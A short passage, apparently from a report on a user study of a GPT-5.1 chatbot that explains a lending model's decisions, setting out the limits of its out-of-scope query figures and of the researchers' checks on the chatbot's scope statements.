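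The same instructions probably raised the share of out-of-scope queries to 77.5%, so that figure isn't an estimate of what applicants would ask a real lender. Xuan and colleagues also treat it as exploratory, because the language model that coded the queries may have made errors. The coding also counted a broad range of queries as out of scope. With the full system, 65.2% of these queries led to a complementary explanation, while most of the others were about the meaning of a term or were broader questions about the model.

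The trial measured how well people recognised out-of-scope questions, not how well the chatbot did. The researchers checked 100 queries by hand, but only for GPT-5.1's choice of function. They did not check whether it made a scope statement whenever the question called for one, or whether its statements were correct. Some participants may have received a wrong scope statement, or none when they needed one, and the improvement in their scores doesn't show how often this happened.
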